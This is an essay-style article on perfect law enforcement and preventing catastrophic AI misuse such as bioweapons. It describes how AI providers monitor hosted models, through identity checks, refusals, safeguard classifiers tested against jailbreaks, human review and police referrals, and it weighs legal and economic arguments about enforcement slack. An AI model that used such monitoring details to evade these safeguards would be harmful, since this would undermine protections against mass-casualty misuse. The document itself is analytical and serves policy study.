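# Perfect enforcement and the prevention of catastrophic AI misuse

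## What perfect enforcement is and how AI providers watch for catastrophic misuse

Perfect enforcement is the prevention, detection or punishment of every, or nearly every, breach of a rule, usually by technology. Legal scholars took up the idea in the 2000s, and many were wary of it. According to *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of automated umpiring that reviews their work, much of this scholarship found good reasons not to hold people to the letter of the law in every case. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have looked instead at the case for perfect enforcement, because they fear acts so destructive that society could not tolerate even a few of them succeeding.

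Enforcement slack is the gap between what the law forbids and what anyone actually stops or punishes. For example, if a police officer watches a road a few afternoons a month, the officer stops some speeding drivers and the rest get away with it. In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) gives speeding and jaywalking as typical cases and explains that there isn't an officer on every street corner or every mile of highway. Custers wants to keep some slack but limit it, because people may stop taking the rules seriously if the gap grows too wide.

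A camera could replace the officer, photograph every speeding car and fine its owner. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides such a system into surveillance, analysis and action, and uses the red-light camera to show that machines can do all three. A sensor detects a car entering the junction after the light has changed, software reads the number plate and looks up the owner's address, and a printer produces the ticket. Even so, operators often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Detection also needs follow-up, because a speed camera whose fines nobody collected would do little more than the officer did to stop speeding. Custers describes police who switch off their number-plate readers because the devices produce more alerts than anyone can follow up.

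A speed bump slows drivers without cameras, fines or records of who drove past. Custers classes it as technoregulation, meaning design that itself enforces a rule, and writes that it makes speeding physically impossible. That is an overstatement, because a driver willing to damage the suspension can take the bump fast, and anyone can speed up again after it.

The fourth method closes that gap with a car whose software caps its speed at the limit. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) pointed out that the computers already in cars, once linked to roadside devices, could in theory stop drivers from speeding, running red lights or tailgating. Requiring this of every car would be what Rich calls an impossibility structure, a government mandate that makes a class of crime practically impossible for everyone.

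Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, distinguished perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction. Perfect prevention makes the forbidden act impossible, as the capped car does. Perfect surveillance leaves the act possible but catches everyone who commits it, as the camera does. Mulligan's examples of enforcement technology in 2008 included red-light cameras and the web crawlers the American record industry used to find illegal music files. Perfect correction reverses a breach after it happens. For example, a car could let its driver pass the limit and then brake itself back to 50, or a website could delete every pirated film soon after someone uploaded it. Rich complains that Mulligan names these kinds but does not consider them separately. The differences are large. A driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital can speed past the camera and argue about the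 fine later, but would arrive late in the capped car.

Other authors use the term more narrowly. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* uses it to mean a government's power to detect and punish every instance of illegal behaviour. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise describes a regime in which the authorities discover and penalise even the most minor infractions. Both definitions cover detection and punishment but leave out blocking a crime before it happens. The same is true of "the Watcher", an imaginary machine in *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* that immediately and unerringly reports the perpetrator of virtually every crime. It would lead to the conviction of a great many murderers and would presumably deter others, but it would do little for the victims of a killer who did not care about prison or meant to die in the attack. Prevention therefore matters more than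 detection when the crime is mass killing.

AI could make enforcement more complete, since staffing has so far been one of its limits. *Superintelligence and Law* attributes today's partial enforcement to the limited attention and administrative capacity of human officials, limits that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale would not share. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024), using traffic law as their example, similarly think automation could dramatically increase the total amount of enforcement.

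### Which acts count as catastrophic misuse

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence. Catastrophic misuse is misuse that causes harm on the scale of mass deaths, such as using a model to make a pandemic weapon.

There is no agreed minimum number of deaths for a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, classifies harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Conventional bombs have killed more people than that, and a billion-dollar theft may kill nobody, so these thresholds are better suited to deciding when a company should take precautions than to defining catastrophe. The case for near-perfect prevention rests on much larger harms.

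The same framework lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Only some of this is catastrophic misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Manipulating an election is deliberate and can do great damage, but it need not cause mass deaths. A cyberattack counts as catastrophic misuse if it would kill on a large scale, for example by disabling critical systems. Biological weapons are the central case, and OpenAI prioritizes testing models for biological capabilities because the potential harm is more severe. Nuclear weapons still require classified expertise and fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

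OpenAI defines its tiers of biological and chemical risk by the help a model can give. At the middle tier, a model can give someone with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. At the top tier, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process itself using connected equipment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which the company released for general use in June 2026, could give a malicious actor significant help towards a biological weapon.

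Fraud, threats, stalking, faked pornography and spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to their victim) are all misuse, but none of them is catastrophic in this sense, and neither is a shooting that kills eight people. This is because police and courts can deal with most crimes afterwards, however wicked, and a society survives the ones they miss. AI companies, however, use many of the same tools against ordinary crime as against catastrophe, and some of their most detailed public accounts of these tools concern ordinary violence.

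### How a provider watches a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, so the provider can inspect both users' requests and the model's answers. When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, its maker can't see what they do with it. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose early versions had a safety filter that users could disable by removing a few lines of code.

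The provider of a hosted model can begin watching for misuse before the first request by checking who the user is. Most of these checks are selective. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for a few uses, such as access to certain capabilities or routine integrity checks. An individual shows a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for a copy of a government ID. Anderljung and Hazell suggest going further by comparing customers with lists of known scammers and potential terrorists.

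Providers can also use identity to decide who gets fuller access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was lifting some safeguards on a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. But checking a passport confirms who someone is, not what they intend, so a first-time attacker with valid papers would pass.

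The next barrier is the model's own training. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing factual, historical and educational discussion.

AI providers back up refusals with safeguard classifiers, models that read requests to an AI system, or its answers, and flag or block dangerous ones. Anthropic builds its biology classifier from written rules that separate permitted from restricted content. Its staff turn the rules into training data, train the classifier, and test it against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the safeguards. When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends that request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. The user still gets an answer, but it would be less useful to an attacker.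 According to *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files.

A classifier can wrongly flag an innocent act, which is a false positive, or miss a dangerous one, which is a false negative. The trouble false positives cause depends on the base rate, the share of all acts or people that are dangerous. If one request in a million is dangerous, a classifier that catches it but also flags one in a thousand harmless requests will raise about a thousand false alarms for each true one.

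Anthropic accepted many false positives. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. That figure reflects a drop in false positives. On false negatives, Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use knowledge serves both medicine and weapons).

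Each message in a harmful plan may seem harmless by itself, so OpenAI looks for patterns within long conversations and across several of them. When its systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review it in context, with restricted access to the user's information. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the company's usage policies, or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which OpenAI does only in a limited number of cases.

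OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked reply as the usual response when a user sets off an alarm, with bans in a very limited set of circumstances. OpenAI is stricter about violence. When its reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately, and it may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals.

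As a last step, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That test suits a person who is about to attack someone better than it suits a weapons project, where the risk might look credible in the early months, long before it looked imminent.

One Canadian case passed through nearly every step. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company did not tell the police because the reviewers did not find credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported police allegations that the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge in February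 2026. OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account only after the name became public. O'Leary wrote that under the company's revised criteria it would now refer the first account to the police. The false negative occurred during human review, after the automated system had flagged the account.

Refusals and classifier blocks prevent misuse because the dangerous answer never reaches the user. An identity check prevents misuse only when it keeps someone out; otherwise it gives investigators a name to work with afterwards. Automated and human account reviews detect misuse. A ban punishes the user and stops them from getting more help through that account, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. A referral reports misuse to the police, and whether it prevents anything depends on how fast they act and what the law allows them to do. People take part mainly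 in the later steps. When Anthropic's system diverts a biology question, software alone performs the surveillance, analysis and action.

These companies also enforce their own policies, which can restrict more than any criminal law does. A virologist whose question Anthropic diverts to a weaker model has usually broken no law. No government ordered the diversion, so it is not an impossibility structure in Rich's sense, even if it feels like one to the virologist.

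*Inside Baseball* lists legal scholars' doubts about perfect enforcement, including the value of productive disobedience, the need for human judgement in emergencies, and the dependence of social and economic life on some routine rule-breaking. These objections apply well to speed limits and even better to unjust laws, but it is harder to see what society gains from leaving someone able to release a plague. A 2010 commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) considers whether we would really decline to switch off murder if we could, a question it credits to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since described a greater danger, a "vulnerable world" in which some attainable technology devastates civilisation by default unless policing or governance changes greatly. But software that looks for the one person planning a massacre has to read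 everyone else's messages too. Do the scholars' objections still hold when the crime is mass killing?

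## Legal arguments for leaving some room to break the law

Some legal scholars favor leaving room to break the law because they worry about unjust laws, others because sensible laws fit some cases badly, and others because they worry about the power of whoever enforces the law. These arguments are hard to apply to an attempt to release a pandemic weapon, because hardly anyone thinks the ban on doing so is unjust or out of date. But enforcing that ban almost perfectly would require restricting and monitoring a great deal of lawful activity, such as asking a chatbot about viruses, and the arguments may still apply to those measures even if they fail against the ban itself.

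### Learning from breaches

Custers compares the development of law to evolution. Mutations give a species genetic variety, natural selection keeps the variants that suit their surroundings, and species with more variety are more likely to survive. Departures from the rules play the role of mutations in law, as when a citizen breaks a rule, an officer overlooks the breach or a judge sets the rule aside. Most departures, like most mutations, do no good, but they give legislators and courts something to choose from. Laws do need replacing. Dutch legislators amend an existing law every five years on average, and the laws they abolish last about 25 years. Custers argues that if technology blocked every departure, lawmakers could more easily miss the signs that a rule had become unfair, and public support for the whole legal system could decline.

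Custers gives the example of blasphemy laws. Many Western countries stopped enforcing them in the 1970s and 1980s, and Canada, Denmark, Ireland and others have since repealed theirs. But because the authorities themselves stopped enforcing these laws, the example supports official discretion better than lawbreaking. Custers would probably accept that, having called a citizen's right to break the law an oxymoron. Custers writes that if such a right existed, it would have to be an officer's right not to enforce the law.

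Schneier (2013), in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, quoted an essay by the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, which argues that people who break laws help to change them. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but until 2001 its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised marijuana. Marlinspike imagined that these states had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s, and asked how people could have decided to allow marijuana if nobody had ever used it, or same-sex marriage if nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship. On this account, people ban conduct they believe is harmful, but a few do it anyway and escape punishment. Their friends and neighbours see that it does little harm, and opinion shifts until the law changes.

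Thomas, who teaches business law and philosophy at the University of Michigan, uses the same two examples. Lax enforcement of the sodomy laws made it easier for gay couples to live together, which activists had long seen as a route to acceptance. Thomas also points out that lax enforcement of the drug laws favored college-educated white people, who could break those laws with little risk and whose attitudes to drugs changed most. Courts still convicted young Black men disproportionately, although drug use differs little between racial groups.

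Readers of Schneier's blog raised two objections. The first was that people could try the forbidden thing somewhere else, which is true if another place allows it and they can get there. The second was that lax enforcement reduces the pressure to change bad laws. Many American drivers think speed limits are too low, but few campaign for higher ones because they can speed and seldom get a ticket. This objection is a good one for laws that bother most voters, but much weaker for laws that burden a small and unpopular minority. Strict enforcement in 1950, for example, would have hurt gay people without inconveniencing anyone with the votes to change the law.

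It is hard to see what anyone would learn from letting someone build a pandemic weapon. Marlinspike's argument works because the forbidden conduct might turn out to be harmless, and society could find out without catastrophe. A plague would clearly be harmful, and defenders can study their own weaknesses through natural outbreaks, exercises and failed plots. But the rules meant to keep people from building such a weapon could be mistaken, because they rest on guesses about which knowledge is dangerous. Anthropic revised one such guess when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. Companies need some way to find these mistakes, but they can do it without anyone defeating their filters, by listening to frustrated researchers or giving some of them fuller access.

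### Civil disobedience

Thomas distinguishes quiet experiments of this sort from civil disobedience, in which people openly break an unjust law to draw attention to the injustice. Perfect prevention would make civil disobedience impossible. Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, traces this point to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose book *Code* (1999) is the source of the slogan "code is law". In Calo's illustration, Rosa Parks would never get to the front of the bus, and the tax that Henry David Thoreau refused to pay would be taken directly from his wages. Protesters would also lose the chance to challenge the law before a judge, because there would be no offence for a court to review.

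Rosa Parks's protest against segregation drew its power from her arrest, so a system that caught and punished every offender would not have stopped it. Secret resistance is more vulnerable to such a system. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to seize people whom slaveholders claimed as escaped slaves, and gave the accused no legal way to dispute the claim. Thomas cites the act as a law that the state had strong reason never to enforce. People who sheltered fugitives depended on secrecy, so perfect detection would have defeated them even without making their actions physically impossible.

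Jonathan Zittrain, whose book *The Future of the Internet* Calo was discussing, worried about "tethered appliances", which stay connected to their makers after the sale. A court can order the maker to remove a feature from every device at once. Zittrain feared that such enforcement would lock in mistakes, dampen creativity and shift power from citizens to government. A hosted AI model is even more tethered, because the user never possesses it and the provider can change what it will do for everyone overnight.

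*Superintelligence and Law* extends these worries to AI agents that enforce the law themselves. They could police online conversation "with ruthless efficiency and zeal", and could punish people who challenge a law before they can argue their case in court. Whoever controlled the agents would gain unprecedented legal power. A company could have them enforce only the laws that suited its business, and an authoritarian government could use them to stifle dissent. East Germany, another of Thomas's examples, had to recruit a large part of its population to spy on the rest. A government with capable enough agents would need far fewer informers, so it would have less to fear if they refused to cooperate.

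One answer is that citizens of a democracy can vote, campaign and sue to change unjust laws. Custers replies that the procedures for changing them are sometimes unjust too, as they were in South Africa under apartheid. That seems right, but Custers exaggerates in claiming that rules built into technology are even harder to challenge than apartheid was. The reason given is that people often cannot tell who set such rules. Opponents of apartheid knew who had made the rules and still risked prison for resisting them, whereas someone who dislikes a website's filter can usually leave the site.

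Releasing a pathogen is not civil disobedience in any of these senses. Protesters want to persuade other people, and a pandemic would kill the people they were trying to persuade. Even rebels against a tyrant would have little use for a weapon that spreads as easily to the tyrant's victims as to the tyrant. Society therefore loses nothing if this form of resistance becomes impossible. But software that scans private messages for signs of a weapons project could be changed to look for signs of a strike or a leak instead. This is function creep, the spread of a monitoring system to purposes beyond the one that justified it. Although the argument from resistance gives no reason to let an attack go ahead, it does give a reason to fix in advance what the monitoring systems may look for and to make that list hard to change in secret.

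### Rules written for partial enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues argue that the people who drafted most existing laws probably assumed that enforcing them would take a lot of work. Police would catch a fraction of offenders and use their judgement about which to pursue. Under those conditions, a rough rule does little harm. A speed limit, for instance, is meant to prevent dangerous driving but also forbids some safe driving, and an officer can ignore a car going slightly too fast on an empty road.

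Automated enforcement removes the leniency that comes from catching only some offences. Suppose the police catch one speeding offence in a hundred and the fine is $200. A habitual speeder then pays an average of $2 per offence. If cameras caught every offence, the same driver would pay $200 each time, a hundredfold increase that no legislator had voted for. Hartzog and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which continuous monitoring could have produced more than 500 tickets on a one-hour commute.

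Sometimes it is better to break a rule than to follow it. Hartzog and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a branch sticks out into the road. A human driver crosses the double yellow line to get round it, but a driverless car that always obeys the line stops suddenly, and the car behind runs into it. In another example, a car drives along a freeway at 15 miles an hour because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic sign. Courts can excuse some breaches through the defence of necessity, which covers crimes that people commit to avoid a more serious harm, but a driver whose car will not cross the line has no chance to use that defence.

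Hartzog and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to conserve inefficiency. When a government automates surveillance, analysis or action, it should deliberately keep some human judgement or delay in another part of the process. For example, a company's cameras in Modesto, California, flagged about 40 cars a day, and police officer Steve Silva spent a few hours each morning checking them and rejected about 20 per cent. Iowa City drafted a stricter rule requiring an officer to witness the offence and issue the ticket on the spot. Hartzog and colleagues would also leave people some countermeasures, such as masks that defeat facial recognition.

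This theory conflates inefficiency with good judgement. Silva's checks were useful because he looked at each photograph and threw out the doubtful ones. If Modesto had instead lost every fifth ticket in the post, enforcement would have been just as inefficient but no fairer. Similarly, a mask protects bank robbers as well as protesters. In these examples, people mostly want to preserve good judgement. Inefficiency is worth having only where it leaves time for that judgement or limits how many people the authorities can pursue.

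Legislators could also rewrite the rules. If cameras are going to catch everyone, a parliament can raise the speed limit, cut the fine and add exceptions for emergencies. In 2017, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett described an extreme version of this idea, the "microdirective", a command that software calculates for each person and situation. A driver with twelve years of experience might get a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. But to make its rules less crude, a government has to watch people more closely. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, objects that a state using microdirectives would know almost everything about its citizens, while they would not know what rules their neighbours lived under. Günther argues that citizens could then no longer put themselves in one another's place, and solidarity between them would break down.

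A law against releasing a pandemic pathogen does not need to be tailored to individual cases. The forbidden act is the harm itself, or the last step before it, and it is very hard to imagine an emergency in which the release would prevent something worse. Checks at earlier stages are much cruder. For example, a filter that blocks questions about how a virus spreads between people uses the topic as a proxy for intent, even though such questions are far more likely to come from a student or a vaccine researcher than from a terrorist.

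Human judgement could correct many of these errors, as Hartzog and colleagues propose. But they had traffic cameras in mind, and they describe the failures of such systems as annoying for the innocent but not catastrophic. Human reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction, as OpenAI's did with the Tumbler Ridge account. Where one miss could kill millions, it makes more sense to block the dangerous answer at once and have a person review any complaint afterwards. Hartzog and colleagues allow for this, since they count an appeal to a person as one way of conserving judgement.

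### Discretion, mercy and moral judgement

Thomas goes further than most of these authors and argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws as fully as it could. The duty would hold even if the state had unlimited money and none of its laws were plainly unjust. It is defeasible, meaning that a strong enough reason can override it. It applies to what Thomas calls maximal enforcement, a very high but not necessarily perfect rate of enforcement, backed by far more resources than states commit today.

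Thomas argues that maximal enforcement can be self-defeating. People obey many laws because they think the forbidden act is wrong, and that motive works better than fear. A state that relies on constant threats may weaken it and then need still more threats. Thomas also thinks maximal enforcement insults citizens, because it treats them all as what the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called a "bad man", someone who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences.

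Günther has a related concern about machines that comply with rules for us. People who follow a rule have to understand it, work out what it requires in the situation and decide to act on it. Others can hold them responsible because they could have done something else. None of this applies to a driver whose car slows itself down. Günther fears that people who seldom exercised moral judgement would gradually lose it, along with their ability to criticise the rules, and so doubts that perfect compliance is a true ideal. But Günther offers no measurements of such a decline, and everyday experience gives some reason to doubt it, since people who lock their front doors do not seem to forget that burglary is wrong.

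Günther does accept some prevention, and writes that it would be difficult to object to the goal behind a chip that keeps a car within the speed limit or stops a drunk driver from starting it. For Günther, the question is one of degree, and the danger comes when technology replaces responsibility altogether. On that view, a society that made one extremely rare crime impossible would still leave its members plenty of chances to practice being good.

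Custers argues for second chances. People lie several times a day on average, according to research Custers cites, and hardly anyone always obeys every rule. Full enforcement would lead people to give up some lawful behaviour for fear of surveillance or punishment (a chilling effect), and it would leave them no room to learn from their mistakes.

These arguments weaken as the crime gets worse. Thomas concedes that it rings "a bit hollow" to warn that enforcement would strip people of their reasons for not murdering one another. A would-be mass killer may deserve mercy, but a court can show it at sentencing, after the police have stopped the attack. Second chances make sense when a person's first mistake would not cause mass deaths. Preventive enforcement also seems less insulting than Thomas suggests, at least when everyone goes through the same check. Most travellers understand that airports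 screen every passenger because staff cannot tell who is dangerous, not because they suspect each one of planning a hijacking.

Thomas's charge of oppression is harder to answer. In Operation LASER, the Los Angeles Police Department worked with the data company Palantir to identify people to monitor, then contacted them more than thirty times a week, directly or through their friends and families. Thomas asks whether this would have been acceptable if the police had done it only to prevent serious wrongs. Likewise, during the war on terror, everyone agreed that mass terrorist attacks were horrific, but people still argued for more than a decade about what governments could do to stop them. A good enough aim may justify heavy surveillance, but someone still has to show that the particular surveillance prevents attacks and that less intrusive measures would not be enough.

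### Searches that reveal only wrongdoing

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, has a large gap that American lawyers might not expect. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they pointed a heat sensor at a house. Four years later, in *Illinois v. Caballes*, it held that walking a drug-sniffing dog round a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search. As Reason explains, the Court thought it critical that the heat sensor could also detect lawful activity, such as taking a bath. A technique that finds contraband with reasonable accuracy and exposes nothing intimate does not count as a search.

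*Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, a 2024 article in the *Connecticut Law Review*, starts from the premise that the Fourth Amendment gives no protection against a device that reveals only illegality. Engineers are making devices that come closer to doing this, so the government may soon be able to detect drugs in a bedroom drawer without opening it, or illegal files on a phone without looking through it. Eventually the government could detect every offence without conducting a search in the constitutional sense. The article argues that warrants and other procedures cannot solve this problem, and that the Constitution should directly protect a marginal amount of lawbreaking because moral and legal progress depends on it.

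One objection is that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding a crime. A detector that exposes only the guilty spares the innocent a search, and many people would prefer a sniffing dog to an officer going through their luggage. The article again answers with the argument from learning, that some people who break the law today will later help reform it. That is persuasive for marijuana and sodomy laws. It does not support protecting a person who grows a pandemic pathogen at home, and courts could protect some minor or contested offences without protecting that one. If a device could detect only such people, it would be hard to find a good reason not to use it.

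No existing tool can detect wrongful intentions without revealing anything else. When dangerous messages are rare, most of a safeguard classifier's flags are false positives, and each one that reaches a human reviewer exposes something private. The doctrine's assumption that a tool can reveal only wrongdoing therefore fails where dangerous messages are rarest.

When a machine reads private messages, people have to rely on the good behaviour of whoever holds those messages, even if no person ever sees most of them. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, compared the bulk collection of private communications to a library in which most of the books stay shut. Hartzog and colleagues compare this with Optic Nerve, a British programme that stored still images from the webcam chats of more than 1.8 million Yahoo users in six months of 2008, whether or not anyone suspected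 them of anything. Many of the images were sexually explicit, and the agency still had them even though most may have gone unseen.

The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, not private companies acting on their own account, so it largely does not apply to an AI provider that scans its customers' conversations under its own policies. Legal limits on that scanning will have to come from existing statutes and contracts or from new legislation.

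### Repealing bad laws and enforcing the rest

Leaving room to break the law also harms some people. When nearly everyone breaks a rule and the police stop only a few of them, the police choose whom to stop. After an officer killed the teenager Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the US Department of Justice investigated the city's police and found that they had enforced jaywalking and similar rules disproportionately against Black residents. Thomas lists similar findings from Jacksonville, Minneapolis and Seattle. Hartzog and colleagues, who want to preserve police discretion, acknowledge the problem and cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who has explored automation as a way to remove it. A traffic camera, for example, can record a violation without giving an officer a pretext to search the car.

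Thomas doubts that fuller enforcement would end the unfairness, because some people are easier to catch than others. Prosecutors have trouble tracing a company's crimes to its senior managers, and rich defendants can delay a case for years, while defendants who cannot afford bail sometimes plead guilty to crimes they did not commit. A neutral policy of catching everyone could still fall hardest on people who already attract the most police attention. This is plausible, but Thomas presents it as likely, not as a measured effect, and it would depend on the offence and the technology.

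Automation has an advantage over police discretion at the first stage of enforcement against AI misuse, because a classifier applies the same test to every user, while an officer chooses whom to stop. This advantage holds only if the classifier's makers check that it does not flag some groups' harmless questions more often than others'. Human reviewers still use discretion when they decide which flags to pursue and which accounts to report, so companies and auditors should look for bias in those decisions.

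Critics of slack would rather repeal the bad laws and enforce the good ones properly. Thomas tests this proposal by comparing two imaginary places. Core City has only the laws it needs, such as those against murder, assault, rape and robbery, and enforces them as fully as possible. Broad Society has many overlapping laws, some of them unnecessary, and enforces them with restraint. Thomas prefers Broad Society. Core City's police could be just as oppressive while pursuing a shorter list of crimes. Broad Society's laws can also make finer distinctions, such as treating domestic violence as a separate crime from assault in general, and it has old laws to use when new technology creates problems.

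A second weakness of the repeal strategy is that legislators cannot repeal a law they do not yet recognise as bad, and the people who suffer under it may need to break it before anyone notices that it is bad. Minnesota's legislators had well over a century to repeal the sodomy laws. On the other hand, letting unenforced laws pile up is dangerous, because any official can use them against an enemy. The two policies are compatible, and Thomas allows that some people might reasonably combine Core City's short list of laws with Broad Society's restraint.

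These arguments don't defeat a much more modest proposal, in which a society tries to prevent mass killing almost perfectly and enforces most of its other laws as it does now. Thomas grants for the sake of argument that maximal enforcement of the law against first-degree murder might be desirable, and denies only that the same follows for other serious crimes. One of Thomas's objections to Core City is that a community shows how seriously it takes an offence by how hard it works to stop it, so pursuing bicycle thieves as relentlessly as serial killers would blur the difference between their crimes. That reasoning supports the modest proposal, because a society that reserved near-perfect prevention for the worst crimes would show that it takes them most seriously.

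### Would we switch off murder?

Zittrain seems to have had little doubt about the answer to his question about murder. He wrote that few people would choose to tolerate a murder, which makes it a good candidate for prevention by design if that were possible. Hartzog and colleagues quote that sentence but still caution strongly against making perfect enforcement a goal. Calo thinks the question is the right one and that the line is hard to draw, since most of us might welcome suicide nets on bridges and object to software locks on music.

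Much of the argument depends on the word "switch", which suggests a device that stops murders, never makes a mistake, costs nothing and has no effect on anyone else. Calo gives a more realistic example. In the 1930s, a few years after Prohibition had failed to stop Americans from drinking, a doctor at a chemical plant found that workers exposed to disulfiram felt ill whenever they drank alcohol, and most of them stopped drinking. If officials had known about the drug earlier, they could have put it in the water supply. It would have reached every household, including those of people who had never broken the law, and nobody could have opted out.

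Even a switch that flawlessly prevented murder would need a definition of murder. Killing in self-defence is not murder, countries disagree about assisted dying, and a government facing an armed uprising might classify every death on its own side as murder, so whoever wrote the definition would decide who could fight back. These cases are rare enough that many people would flip the switch anyway, but they show that the worries about crude rules and about resistance still apply somewhat to murder. Those worries barely apply to a ban on releasing a pandemic pathogen, because a decent legal system would not want to excuse any version of that act.

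Mulligan's article, according to its subtitle, is about "when to limit and when to use technology" in enforcing the law. Two of the warnings that Günther takes from it can help decide where perfect enforcement is appropriate. Mulligan wrote that perfect enforcement eliminates discretion, which counts against using it for laws that need discretion to work fairly. Mulligan also wrote that perfect enforcement makes it harder to build momentum for changing unjust or unwise laws, which counts against using it where the law itself may be mistaken. These warnings give little reason to avoid perfectly enforcing a ban on mass killing. Both apply to a rule that no chatbot may discuss how viruses evolve, since the rule's fairness depends on who is asking and why, and it may be too broad.

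Custers wants society to choose which rules demand unconditional compliance, and complains that technology companies already decide what counts as hate speech or fake news without any parliamentary debate. The same complaint applies to biology, where AI companies have chosen for themselves which questions are too dangerous to answer. They may have chosen well, but citizens had little say. A legislature could set the principle that mass killing warrants near-perfect prevention and leave engineers to work out the filters. It would still have to decide how much lawful research and private conversation to sacrifice. To stop a pandemic weapon reliably, the authorities have to intervene months before its release, when the attacker may have done only what a vaccine researcher would also do.

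## Blocking an act beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards

Most criminal law leaves people free to act and punishes them if they break a rule. Economists have modeled when that is good enough. They explain why a sensible government leaves most laws partly unenforced, and why the usual reasoning fails against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

### What punishment can and cannot deter

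In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) analysed crime as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in some other way. Suppose an offence brings a gain worth b and carries a probability p of a punishment as bad as losing a sum f. Someone who is indifferent to risk will offend when b is greater than p·f. A burglar who expects to steal $1,000, but has a one-in-ten chance of a prison sentence as bad as losing $20,000, faces an expected punishment of $2,000 and so will not commit the burglary.

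A government can deter burglars by raising the chance of conviction or the severity of punishment, but convicting more of them takes more police officers, judges and juries. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly. He saw something like this policy in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But experienced judges often say that the chance of conviction deters people more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, that means offenders on balance enjoy risk, in which case a tiny chance of conviction is no longer the best policy.

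Becker's central question was "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". His answer was the numbers that minimise the total of the harm from crime, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. Some enforcement slack is therefore optimal in this model, because beyond some point catching one more offender would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

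Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, agreed that cost is the decisive reason to stop short of full enforcement. With enough police officers, a government could identify almost every speeding car. Stigler thought the hunts for England's Great Train Robbers and for Martin Luther King's killer suggested that few sane criminals could escape a determined enough search. But such searches are enormously expensive, and he expected governments to come close to paying for them only when a crime was extremely important.

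Harsher penalties have drawbacks as a substitute for more police. Stigler pointed out that if a state cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Police who face no limits on whom they charge will also get innocent people convicted. This is unjust, and it weakens deterrence because people who risk punishment even if they obey the law have less to lose by breaking it.

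A pandemic attack is an extremely serious crime, so Stigler's argument supports spending a great deal to combat it. But spending the money on catching the attacker afterwards may achieve nothing. Let F be the worst punishment that a state can impose. If the attacker values the attack at more than F, then b is greater than p·F even when capture is certain (p = 1). For example, if the attack is worth 10 to the attacker and the worst punishment is a loss of 8, the attacker still gains 2 and goes ahead. The clearest case is an attacker who means to die in the attack and so cannot be punished afterwards. On Stigler's logic, an attacker who already faces the worst punishment for killing ten people also has no reason to avoid killing more.

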